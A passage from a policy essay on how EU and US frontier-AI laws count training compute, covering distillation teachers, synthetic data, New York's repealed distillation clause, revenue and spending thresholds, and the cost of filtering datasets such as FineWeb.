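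The DeepSeek example therefore only weakly supports the argument about teachers. It shows that a quoted training cost can be far below the cost of developing a model, but the reasoning teacher probably accounts for little of the difference. V3's training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and even doubling that to allow for teachers would leave it below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The argument is stronger when a teacher has a large pre-training run of its own, as Meta's Behemoth did.

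The case for counting this work in full is also stronger when the student needs little training. *Compress-Distill* (2026) trained 55 small models on a larger model's written reasoning. Running the teacher on 345,383 questions took about 348 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, and shortening the correct answers took another 76. Training all 55 students took 281 chip-hours, so the data work used about 1.5 times as many as the training, even without counting the teacher's own training. The student that needed the most training took 26.7 chip-hours. If a company had wanted only that student and had still run the teacher on every question, generating the answers would have taken 13 times as many chip-hours as training the student.

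### Where research stops

The hardest problem for a full count is that research has no natural starting point. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method its researchers had introduced in 2024. GRPO has a model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. It simplifies PPO, an older method that also trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well answers will score. A developer that counts the research behind R1 could include the work on GRPO, then the work on PPO, and so on back through the history of machine learning.

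The exemption for open resources excludes some of this earlier work. Another company's researchers published PPO in 2017, so DeepSeek would not have to count the cost of developing it. But GRPO and V2 were DeepSeek's own recent work. According to the V3 report, DeepSeek had thoroughly validated the main features of V3's architecture in V2, so V2 served as a very large experiment for V3 as well as being a released model with its own users.

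Casper and colleagues reply that work counts if it is proximal, meaning directed at training a particular model, though they accept that basic research is a grey area. Before training R1, DeepSeek tested its approach on a model with 30 billion parameters, and the good results gave it the confidence to scale up. Those tests were preparation for R1, so they would clearly count as proximal, although DeepSeek's cost table has no line for them. It is less certain that they meet the later requirement that work be upstream, because R1 inherited none of the smaller model's weights.

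The test is inconclusive for V2 and GRPO. That is not a good reason to leave out datasets and teachers, which are much easier to connect to a particular model, but it does limit how precise a full count can be. For V3, the reasonably clear part of the rule might add a few hundred thousand dollars for the reasoning teacher, while the part that Casper and colleagues leave open could add tens of millions. Two honest accountants could follow their principles and still disagree about V3's cost by a factor of five or more.

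## The European middle course of counting generated data but not the teacher's training

The EU's rule falls between the narrow count and the full one. A developer must include the computation used to generate its synthetic data but can leave out the computation used to train the model that generated it. If Microsoft applied this rule to phi-4, it would add the computation GPT-4o used to generate training text, which Epoch AI put at about 25% of phi-4's pre-training budget, but not the computation used to train GPT-4o.

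Providers now have a financial reason to count correctly. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### Recital 111

The 10^25 threshold in Article 51 of the AI Act applies to "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training", where "its" refers to the model. The article doesn't explain what "cumulative" covers. The closest thing to a definition is in recital 111, part of the law's explanatory introduction, which includes the computation used for any work before deployment that is "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". The recital's examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

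Courts use a recital to interpret a law, but it creates no duties of its own. This one makes it hard to argue that generated data should be left out. It is less clear whether a teacher's training counts. A lab that trains a large model mainly to teach a smaller one is surely trying to enhance the smaller one's capabilities, so the recital's wording could cover the large model's training. The lab's lawyers could answer that Article 51 concerns only the student's own training, not that of a different model. But generating synthetic data for the student isn't part of the student's own training either, and the recital includes it.

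### The draft of April 2025

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a working paper open for comment for a month, gave the first official interpretation of the recital. It counted only work that forms part of the model's training, such as pre-training and reinforcement learning, and work that feeds directly into that training, such as synthetic data generation. It excluded activities before the large pre-training run, such as research, prototyping and small test runs.

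Casper and colleagues cite the draft as support for including data curation and the teacher models used for distillation, but the draft mentions neither. Curation could qualify as work that feeds directly into training, and so could running a teacher to produce its outputs. Training the teacher contributes less directly. The closest provision concerns models built from other models' parameters, for which the developer would have counted the original models' training. That provision wouldn't apply to distillation, because a student doesn't reuse its teacher's parameters. Their reading is therefore an inference, and a weak one for teachers.

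Read literally, the draft's timing condition also contradicted the draft's own example of what to include. A developer that pre-trains a model on synthetic data has to generate at least some of that data before pre-training starts, and the condition excluded work done then.

Some developers buy synthetic data or generate it with another company's model. They may not know how much computation generating the data took, or how many outputs the supplier rejected for each one it delivered. The draft would have let them use reasonable estimates if they documented their method.

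### What the final guidelines include

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* replaced the draft on 18 July 2025 and define training compute in two ways. A developer checking whether its model is general-purpose, for which the indicative figure is 10^23 operations, counts only compute that directly contributed to updating the model's weights, which is close to the narrow count. For the 10^25 threshold, the developer must estimate cumulative compute. The general rule here drops the draft's timing condition and includes "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

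For synthetic data that the public can't access, the developer counts every forward pass used to generate it, including those for discarded outputs. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed them to arrive at the 10.

This can make a large difference. The invented student model from earlier took 1.2 × 10^23 operations to train, and its teacher used 10^23 to write a quarter of the training text. If the teacher had written ten tokens for every one the developer kept, generating the text would have taken 10^24 operations. The student's cumulative total would then be 1.12 × 10^24, about nine times the compute of its own training run, even though the 6 × 10^24 operations used to train the teacher don't count.

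The guidelines don't mention soft labels, but the general rule seems to cover the computation used to produce them, which can easily exceed the computation used to train the student. If the same teacher supplied probabilities for all 2 trillion tokens of the student's training text, it would use 2 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^23 operations, more than three times the student's training run. The ratio depends only on the sizes of the two models. Training takes three times as many operations per parameter as running a model, so a teacher more than three times the student's size will use more computation to label the text than the student uses to train on it.

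The guidelines don't list dataset curation as either included or excluded. Under the general rule, running a classifier over billions of web pages should probably count because it affects what the model learns, and so should running a model to compress a dataset. The European Commission also advises developers who contest a classification to supply information that may bear on the model's capabilities, including "data curation and processing techniques." Training the classifier would not count, since the guidelines exempt the training of auxiliary models.

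The final text also requires developers to estimate their cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins, so they have to predict how much data they will generate later and how much of it they will reject. The draft asked them to estimate only their pre-training compute at that point and to monitor the rest as they went along. The final text allows an error of 30% in the estimate.

### What the guidelines leave out

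The European Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". This is a good reason to ignore machine-written text in a web crawl, but a poor one to ignore data that a developer generated and published itself, because the developer knows where that data came from. Casper and colleagues suggested counting a developer's own recently released data, but the guidelines do not require this, so a lab could apparently publish its synthetic dataset, train on it and leave its generation out of the total. The main deterrent is that competitors could then use the dataset too.

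Research is exempt if it improves the model only through what people learn from it. The exemption covers failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards. But rejected samples count when they come from a batch that the developer partly used, so the total depends on where one experiment ends and another begins. Suppose a lab generates a million answers and keeps 100,000. If it treats the work as one process, it counts the full million. If it generates ten batches of 100,000, keeps one whole batch and discards the other nine as failed experiments, it might claim that only 100,000 count. The guidelines don't define an experiment precisely enough to rule out that claim.

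Evaluations, red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) and recomputation to save memory are also exempt. None of these makes the model more capable.

The exemption that matters most here is for compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation", along with auxiliary models such as reward models. The Commission gives no reason for it, and its general rule doesn't supply one, because a teacher clearly contributes to its student's capabilities. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft with the final text, notes that the Commission added examples of what to exclude, but it doesn't explain the change either. The Commission did explain why it raised the indicative figure for a general-purpose model from 10^22 to 10^23, saying that several of the smaller models behind the original figure came from non-commercial research groups.

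The exemption applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". A model can serve as its own teacher, as when an early version writes text on which the developer trains it further. The phrase presumably means that the developer need not count the early version's training a second time as the training of a teacher, which would avoid the double counting that came from adding DeepSeek-R1's full cost to DeepSeek-V3's. The developer must still count that training once, because the guidelines require developers to count anything that directly updated the model's weights.

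A lab can therefore still stay below the EU's threshold by splitting compute between a teacher and a student, as it can in California, but in the EU the compute used to generate private data counts toward the student's total. For example, a lab could use 9 × 10^24 operations to train the teacher, 5 × 10^23 to generate the data and 9 × 10^24 to train the student. The student's total would be 9.5 × 10^24, just below the threshold of 10^25.

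If the teacher exceeds the threshold, the guidelines may apply to it directly, even if the lab never sells access to it. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market when a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. Teaching a commercial model might be such a process. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a lab could argue that this exclusion covers a private teacher. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

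The European Commission may also revise its guidelines. In May 2026, the web page for *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 version. Legislators amended the AI Act later that year, and the European Parliament expects the Act to take full effect in 2028.

### A conflicting summary

DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives a different account of distillation. In discussing the 10^23 figure for general-purpose models, the firm says the total for a distilled or quantised version of a model must include the compute used to create the original.

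The firm is right about quantisation. Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer digits, so the original training run still determined them. But the guidelines contradict the summary on distillation. They count only compute that directly contributed to weight updates toward the 10^23 figure, and they expressly exempt the training of parent models from the cumulative total used for the 10^25 threshold.

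The confusion may come from an earlier passage, where the European Commission says that distillation, quantisation and merging weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It therefore treats everything a provider does downstream of a large pre-training run as development of the same model. If a distilled version were legally the same model as its teacher, it would share the teacher's classification however little compute its own training used. A student with its own large pre-training run would probably be a separate model, because the Commission considers that run the start of a model's lifecycle. It is less certain whether a small student that a provider trains briefly on a larger model's outputs would also be separate.

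According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Fine-tuning a large open model on a teacher's answers normally takes far less than that.

### The test proposed by outside experts

While preparing the guidelines, the Commission had its Joint Research Centre assemble a group of outside experts, some of whom studied how to count compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, recommend a narrower count than the one the Commission adopted. Their test has two questions:

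- Does the computation directly update the final model's weights?
- Does it create inputs made specifically for this model that depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question is meant to separate work tied to one model from work that several models could use. Erben and colleagues liken a reusable synthetic dataset to an ordinary one. They don't think the computation used to make it belongs to any one model, because a developer can store it, sell it or train five unrelated models on it. They also want companies that generate their own data to be treated the same as companies that buy it.

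Their main example of work that should count is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network proposed moves, and a search program explored how the game might continue and returned improved suggestions. The network then trained on those suggestions. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move, while training on the result took about 10^11, so counting only the weight updates would leave out about 99.8% of the computation. The search used the network's current state at every step, so the answer to the second question is yes, and all of the computation counts.

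The other case is Tülu 405B, an open language model from AllenAI. After the model's main training, AllenAI applied direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour the better one. Tülu and a pool of outside models first answered a set of prompts. GPT-4o graded the answers, and AllenAI paired some of the better ones with worse ones. A frozen copy of Tülu, called the reference model, then assigned a probability to each answer. Training compared those probabilities with those from the model being trained.

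Erben and colleagues leave out everything up to the pairs, because another developer could reuse the prompts, answers and grades. They count the reference model's calculations, which would be useless for training any other model, and the final training. Together these take 8 operations per parameter per token, so for 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens the total is

8 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^8) ≈ 5 × 10^20 operations.

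The model's earlier training had taken 4 × 10^25, about 80,000 times as much. The study proposes waiving detailed tracking of techniques that together take less than 20% of the total, so AllenAI wouldn't normally have to itemise this stage. The stage raised Tülu's average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2.

The Commission's guidelines would also count the compute used to generate and grade the answers, unless the data were public. This would hardly change Tülu's total. Generating ten times as many tokens as the final training used, with models of Tülu's size, would have taken only about 1.2 × 10^21 operations. The two rules give very different totals only when generated data makes up a large part of the training set, as it did for phi-4, or when the developer rejects most of the data it generates.

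### Where the study and the guidelines part

Erben and colleagues admit that their treatment of synthetic data conflicts with recital 111, which lists it as something to count. Their main practical objection to counting it is that a model might write 10 answers or 100 for each one the developer keeps, so no fixed amount of computation corresponds to one item of data. The Commission resolved this by counting every output, including the rejected ones. This works well for a developer that generated the data and kept its logs, but it is little help to one that bought a finished dataset.

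| Work | Draft guidelines | Final guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing private synthetic data | Counted | Counted, with rejected outputs | Not counted if reusable |
| Writing public synthetic data | Counted, with no exemption | Not counted | Not counted if reusable |
| Filtering a dataset | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, probably counted | Not counted |
| Running a teacher for soft labels | Not mentioned, probably counted | Not mentioned, probably counted | Counted |
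| Training a teacher | Not mentioned | Not counted | Not counted in ordinary distillation |
| Training a reward model | Not mentioned | Not counted | Not counted if frozen before use |
| Training models whose weights the new model reuses | Counted | Counted | Counted, but sometimes only the largest |

The last row can change the total tenfold. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Under the guidelines, the total would be 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, or 10^25, because they doubt that combining models adds much capability. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this by joining many models of similar size.

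The study's treatment of soft labels doesn't fit its own test very well. A fixed teacher that reads a fixed text gives the same probabilities whatever the student has learned. A developer with enough storage could save the probabilities and train several students on them, just as it could with synthetic text. The answer to the second question should therefore be no, yet Erben and colleagues list soft labels among the things to count. The answer would be yes if the student wrote the text and the teacher scored it, because the text would change as the student improved.

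Reusable work can also depend on a model's current state. DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved problems to produce training material both during its own reinforcement learning and, once trained, for R1. The answers it wrote during its own training depended on what it had learned so far, so generating them would count toward R1-Zero's total. But under the study's test, the answers it later wrote for R1 are reusable data, so the cost of generating them is excluded from R1's total.

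The Commission's guidelines are more consistent here. They count the compute used to generate the answers whether the lab uses them at once or saves them for later fine-tuning, provided the lab keeps them private. Since the law is meant for assessing what a model can do, this rule seems better than one based on whether someone else could have used the data.

### Whether a teacher's contribution is traceable

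The guidelines give no argument for leaving out a teacher's training, but the study by Erben and colleagues does. They argue that even if developers published complete records of every auxiliary model, a regulator could add up the training compute but would find it extremely difficult to tell how much of it had led to better data for the final model. Even if someone had measured the improvement due to one auxiliary model, they add, there would be no reliable way to convert that improvement into a number of operations.

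This makes it hard to assign the student a precise share of the teacher's training, but the rest of the count doesn't use such shares. Every operation in pre-training counts the same, whether the model was training on a mathematical proof or an advertisement. The Commission counts all 100 samples in its example, regardless of what the rejected 90 contributed. Erben and colleagues themselves count all of AlphaGo Zero's search without measuring how much each part improved the network.

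Erben and colleagues also make an exception for models that train each other. In a generative adversarial network, one model produces images, a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. They would count the training of both. Measuring how much the second model's compute contributed to the quality of the images is no easier than measuring how much a teacher contributed to a language model. So the reason for the exception must be that the two models depend on each other, not that the contribution can be traced.

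The claim is strongest where records of the teacher's training are missing. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of graded answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed models whose developers never disclosed their compute. A company that trains on it can't look up the missing figures. But a lab that trained its own teacher knows how many operations it used and which of the teacher's outputs it gave to the student. It could also measure the teacher's effect by training identical small students on the outputs of teachers with different amounts of training. The result might not hold for a frontier model, and it wouldn't give a general way to convert a teacher's operations into a student's, but it would be evidence of how much that teacher's training mattered.

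Tülu illustrates why all of a teacher's training shouldn't count automatically. GPT-4o only graded answers for one small stage, which raised the average score by three points. Adding all of GPT-4o's training to Tülu's total would greatly overstate GPT-4o's contribution. This argument is much weaker for a lab that builds a large private model and uses its probabilities to train a smaller one on trillions of tokens. The Commission's exemption treats the two cases alike, and in the second it excludes what may be the largest single item in the student's development.

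## Rules that cover distilled models by name or measure the company instead

A law can take account of a teacher model without adding its training to the student's total. It can give the student the same legal status as the teacher, however little computation the student's own training run took, or it can measure the size of the company that built both models. New York enacted a rule about distilled models in December 2025 and repealed it three months later. Measures of company size remain in both states' current laws and appear in several federal proposals.

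### New York's distillation clause

The original RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The definition also included a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model that met both thresholds, if the developer spent more than $5 million on compute for the distilled model.

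Suppose a lab trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations and distils it into a student with 2 × 10^25. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, the teacher's run costs about $140 million and the student's about $14 million. Both are frontier models under the original Act, and nobody has to work out how much of the teacher's training to assign to the student. California's definition would probably cover only the teacher.

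The Act's "compute cost" meant the cost of the final training run, at average US cloud prices when training began. The cost of running the teacher to generate training data therefore didn't count towards the $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, or 7% of the main threshold.

The $100 million test for the teacher would have become harder to meet as computing got cheaper. That sum bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, it would buy nearly 3 × 10^26 by late 2026. A teacher could then be trained with well over 10^26 operations and still fall outside the law, along with all its students.

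A lab could also have avoided the clause by keeping both teacher and student below 10^26 operations, as it could under California's law. The clause covered only students of models that met the main test, which kept coverage from extending endlessly to students of students. But this meant a lab could have trained an intermediate model on the teacher's outputs and then trained its product only on the intermediate model's outputs.

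The Act defined distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". DeepSeek trained R1 on answers from R1-Zero, a model of the same size, so this training wouldn't have counted as distillation at any scale. Reinforcement learning in which the teacher only grades the student's answers probably wouldn't have counted either. The Act set no test for similarity, so a lab could have argued that a student scoring a few points below its teacher was not similar enough.

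The definition was very broad in another respect, because it set no minimum for the teacher's contribution. A model trained on trillions of tokens of human text and a few thousand answers from a larger model might have counted as distilled. The student's developer also did not have to own the teacher.

But the Act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on the final runs of frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have had no duties, even though the result counted as a frontier model. The clause therefore mattered mostly to companies that had trained a large teacher themselves. They would have had to publish a safety protocol for the student as well, and could not have deployed it if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley describes the $5 million as a minimum for any frontier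 model, but in the enacted text it applies only to distilled ones.

### Why New York dropped it

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on December 19, 2025, on the condition that legislators amend it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the legislators had already agreed to replace the compute-cost thresholds with a revenue test. The original text was to take effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, so the distillation clause seems to have been in force for eight days. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

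The amendment, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the original article. It adopts California's definition of a frontier model, which has no cost test. It also removes the distillation clause, so the law no longer covers the student model in the example.

The main stated reason for the changes was consistency with California. Cooley reports that the governor's memo raised concerns about the original text, but gives no separate reason for removing the distillation clause. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the wider changes to pressure from the technology industry, while the sponsors wanted stronger safeguards. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* had listed explicit coverage of distilled models among the differences between the two states, so matching California meant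 removing it. The clause was repealed before anyone had time to try it, so the repeal is poor evidence that it was unworkable.

New York's law still covers the teacher if its own training exceeds the threshold, even if the lab never releases it. A large developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally, and must normally send the state a summary of its assessments every three months. A new state office will recommend changes to the law each year from 2028, so the distillation clause could return.

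The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) targets foreign adversaries that extract capabilities from American models. Because the bill aims to protect the teacher model's owner, it doesn't need to settle how to classify the student model.

### Revenue tests

New York now uses the same revenue test as California. A frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks only if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

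California's legislators first proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million, which the State Assembly described as a way to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The Assembly's later *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025) lists the increase to $500 million among several changes made to address opposition to the bill.

Revenue is a practical measure because companies already calculate it, and it doesn't change when a lab moves computation from a student model to a teacher. But in both states, revenue matters only if a company has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company with $10 billion in sales that used distillation to help keep every run below that threshold would have no duties under either law. The revenue test therefore spares small companies some work but doesn't settle how to count a teacher's training compute.

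A revenue test can also miss a rich company. Suppose a lab raises $3 billion from investors, trains a model above the threshold and has almost no sales. It must report serious safety incidents, and publish a transparency report if it deploys the model, but it doesn't need a risk framework. This is a serious weakness in a test meant to identify companies with large resources, since a lab can pay for training with investors' money as easily as with customers'.

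### Spending tests

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This approach would make upstream work easier to count, because a regulator could include the cost of a dataset used for five models without dividing it among them.

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft statute that measures a company's spending. It would require any developer that spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous 36 months to publish a safety framework. The total includes data acquisition, staff and outside contractors, but not general overheads. The full cost of training a teacher model counts, as does the cost of a failed run. The draft has no compute threshold, and this duty has no revenue test,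 so it would apply to a rich lab with no sales.

The total would come from accounts prepared under standard US rules. A newly covered company would have 120 days to comply after the spending first appeared in its audited statements. Companies would still need to use some judgement, because the draft counts only spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and the data for it. For example, a company that also builds advertising software would have to decide which engineers' salaries to include.

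*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, relied partly on company revenue. According to a forum post, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, it combined a compute threshold with annual revenue thresholds of $50 million for basic duties and $500 million for heavier ones.

The following month, Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported the introduction of the FRONTIER Act. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), adds a spending test that counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, whether the company records the expense immediately or over several years. This seems broad enough to include datasets and teacher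 models, though the bill names neither.

| Rule | Compute test | Company test for heavier duties | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than $100 million on final runs of frontier models | Covered by name above $5 million |
| California's law and the amended RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Not named |
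| Ball's draft | None | At least $1 billion in spending over 36 months | Not named |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, large developer | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending over 36 months | Not named |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, very large developer | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending over 36 months | Not named |

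*Congress moves at tech pace*, another forum post, estimates that the top tier would include about five companies. Those companies would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety work continuously, while companies in the middle tier would need only an annual audit.

The FRONTIER Act only partly solves the problem of rich labs with no sales, because a developer must pass both company tests. A developer that spent $5 billion and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier, unless interest on its investors' money counted as revenue. But the lower revenue figure would bring in a lab soon after it started selling.

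Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. When reviewing the thresholds, they would have to consider advances in algorithms and hardware, which suggests that the drafters expected the thresholds to become too strict. Distillation could instead make them too lenient. If student models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations became dangerous, lowering the compute threshold to cover them would require a new law.

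### How much research spending goes to final runs

The estimates by Denain and Wu for three companies show how much more a spending test captures than the training of released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Release dates of models included | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | April 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 2025 | 22.6% |
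| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% |

The release dates lag the spending by three months because companies pay for training before they release a model. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Neither disclosed the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu calculated it from estimated operations:

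cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Suppose a run takes 10^24 operations on Nvidia's H800, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $2.2 million. It could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million across the ranges Denain and Wu use, which are 15–35% for utilisation and $1.50 to $3 for the price. To estimate the overall range, Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs.

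MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost is estimated at $18 million (90% range $5 million to $51 million). Without the Hailuo family, the company's share falls to 12.2% (6.4% to 23.5%). This is a lower bound, because Hailuo's final runs could be removed from the calculation but the research behind them could not. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only outside computing services, and adding the cost of its own hardware would reduce its share somewhat.

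The OpenAI figure is at least as uncertain. Epoch AI took the company's spending from press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, the latter being one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. If it had assumed three, the total would be $6 billion and the share about 8%.

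The estimate also depends on GPT-4.5, for which Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, but the gap between them is larger than the roughly $500 million estimated for all of OpenAI's final runs in the period. The conclusion that final runs accounted for less than half of the spending is therefore much more certain than any of the percentages.

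Nobody outside the companies can divide the rest of the money among experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The reported split between OpenAI's training and research doesn't help, because Epoch doesn't know how the company distinguishes them. Training a teacher model counts as a final run if the teacher was released, and as part of the remainder if it was kept private. Up to $4.5 billion of OpenAI's compute spending could in principle have gone to datasets and private teachers, but the true amount could be a small fraction of that.

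In March 2026, Denain and Wu hoped that stock-market filings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide more data. A filing could give the total spent on research compute, but calculating a comparable share would also require knowing the training compute of each released model. The estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai were possible largely because those companies publish most of their models.

The shares allow a rough comparison between the $1 billion spending test and a compute threshold. A company that puts 9.6% to 22.6% of its research compute spending into final runs would reach $1 billion after spending about $96 million to $226 million on those runs. At Heim and Koessler's price, that buys 1.4 to 3.2 × 10^26 operations. Salaries and data purchases would bring the company to $1 billion sooner. The two tests therefore begin to apply at broadly similar scales, although the spending test covers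 three years of work and the compute threshold covers a single model.

The two kinds of rules differ most for a company that saves money through distillation, because the more it saves, the less likely a spending test is to cover it. MiniMax used millions of Claude's answers to train its own models. Its compute spending, repeated for three years, would come to $423 million, and adding its other costs might not bring the total to $1 billion.

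### Which models to examine

A company's size doesn't show which of its models could be dangerous. A large developer may have dozens of models, from a small speech recogniser to an unreleased teacher. The FRONTIER Act's July text requires a developer's safety framework to apply to each of its frontier models, so coverage again depends on the threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill's definition of a frontier model, like California's, doesn't mention datasets or teachers. A student trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could therefore fall outside the framework even at one of the largest companies.

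Ball's draft leaves the choice to the developer, whose framework must state which models and training runs it covers and give reasons for any exclusions. A lab would find it awkward to explain publicly why it had left out a student model nearly as capable as its covered teacher. But the draft lets the lab exclude models that can't pose serious catastrophic risks, and the lab would make that judgement first. A legislature could instead combine a spending test with New York's original approach. The law would select companies by their spending, then cover any capable model they had distilled from a larger one. It would still need a good definition of distillation, but nobody would have to add the teacher's operations to the student's.

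The newest federal bills make it more important which models a rule covers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. If the act's definition of an advanced model left out distilled students, a lab could release a student without approval while it waited for a licence to release the teacher.

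The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced it as a bill for frontier AI but gave no threshold. These evaluators could test a student model directly, whatever its training had cost. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would also let a federal AI centre require companies to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". To enforce a limit on computing, the centre would need to decide whether training a teacher model counts as one of those inputs. If it did not count, a company could stay within the limit by moving work from the student to the teacher.

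## What building, filtering and compressing a dataset costs

Counting dataset work matters only if the work is large enough to change the total. For small research models, dataset work often takes more computation than training does. For a run as large as DeepSeek-V3's, published figures suggest that filtering would add a few per cent at most. But good data can save far more computation than it takes to produce, and that saving matters more to the link between compute and capability than the computation filtering adds.

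### From web crawl to training set

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe a filtering pipeline in unusual detail in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They started from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted the main text from each page. They then removed adult sites, non-English pages and highly repetitive pages, which left about 36 trillion tokens.

To find near-duplicates they used MinHash, which reduces a document's five-word sequences to 112 numerical fingerprints. They sorted the fingerprints into 14 groups of 8 and treated two documents as duplicates if all 8 matched in any group. If two documents have a fraction s of their combined sequences in common, the chance of a match is

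1 − (1 − s^8)^14,

or about 77% when s is 0.75 and 5% when s is 0.5.

Removing duplicates within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens. Removing them across all snapshots left only 4 trillion, but models trained on that smaller set did little better than models trained on data with the duplicates left in. In a 2013 snapshot, the text kept by this stricter process was worse than the text it removed. Penedo and colleagues therefore removed duplicates only within snapshots. A few simple rules, such as dropping pages where hardly any lines end in punctuation, cut the total to 15 trillion tokens. Extraction and deduplication run on ordinary processors, so figures in AI chip-hours exclude them.

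The last step was to pick out educational pages. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored a sample of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. Penedo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 410,000 of those scores and used the other 50,000 to check it. The classifier then scored all 15 trillion tokens, using 6,000 hours of Nvidia H100 time. Penedo and colleagues kept only the pages that scored 3 or more, which left a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens called FineWeb-Edu.

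This step takes little compute because the classifier is small. Running Llama-3-70B on the whole corpus instead would have taken about 2 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.1 × 10^24 operations, nearly two-thirds as many as training DeepSeek-V3.

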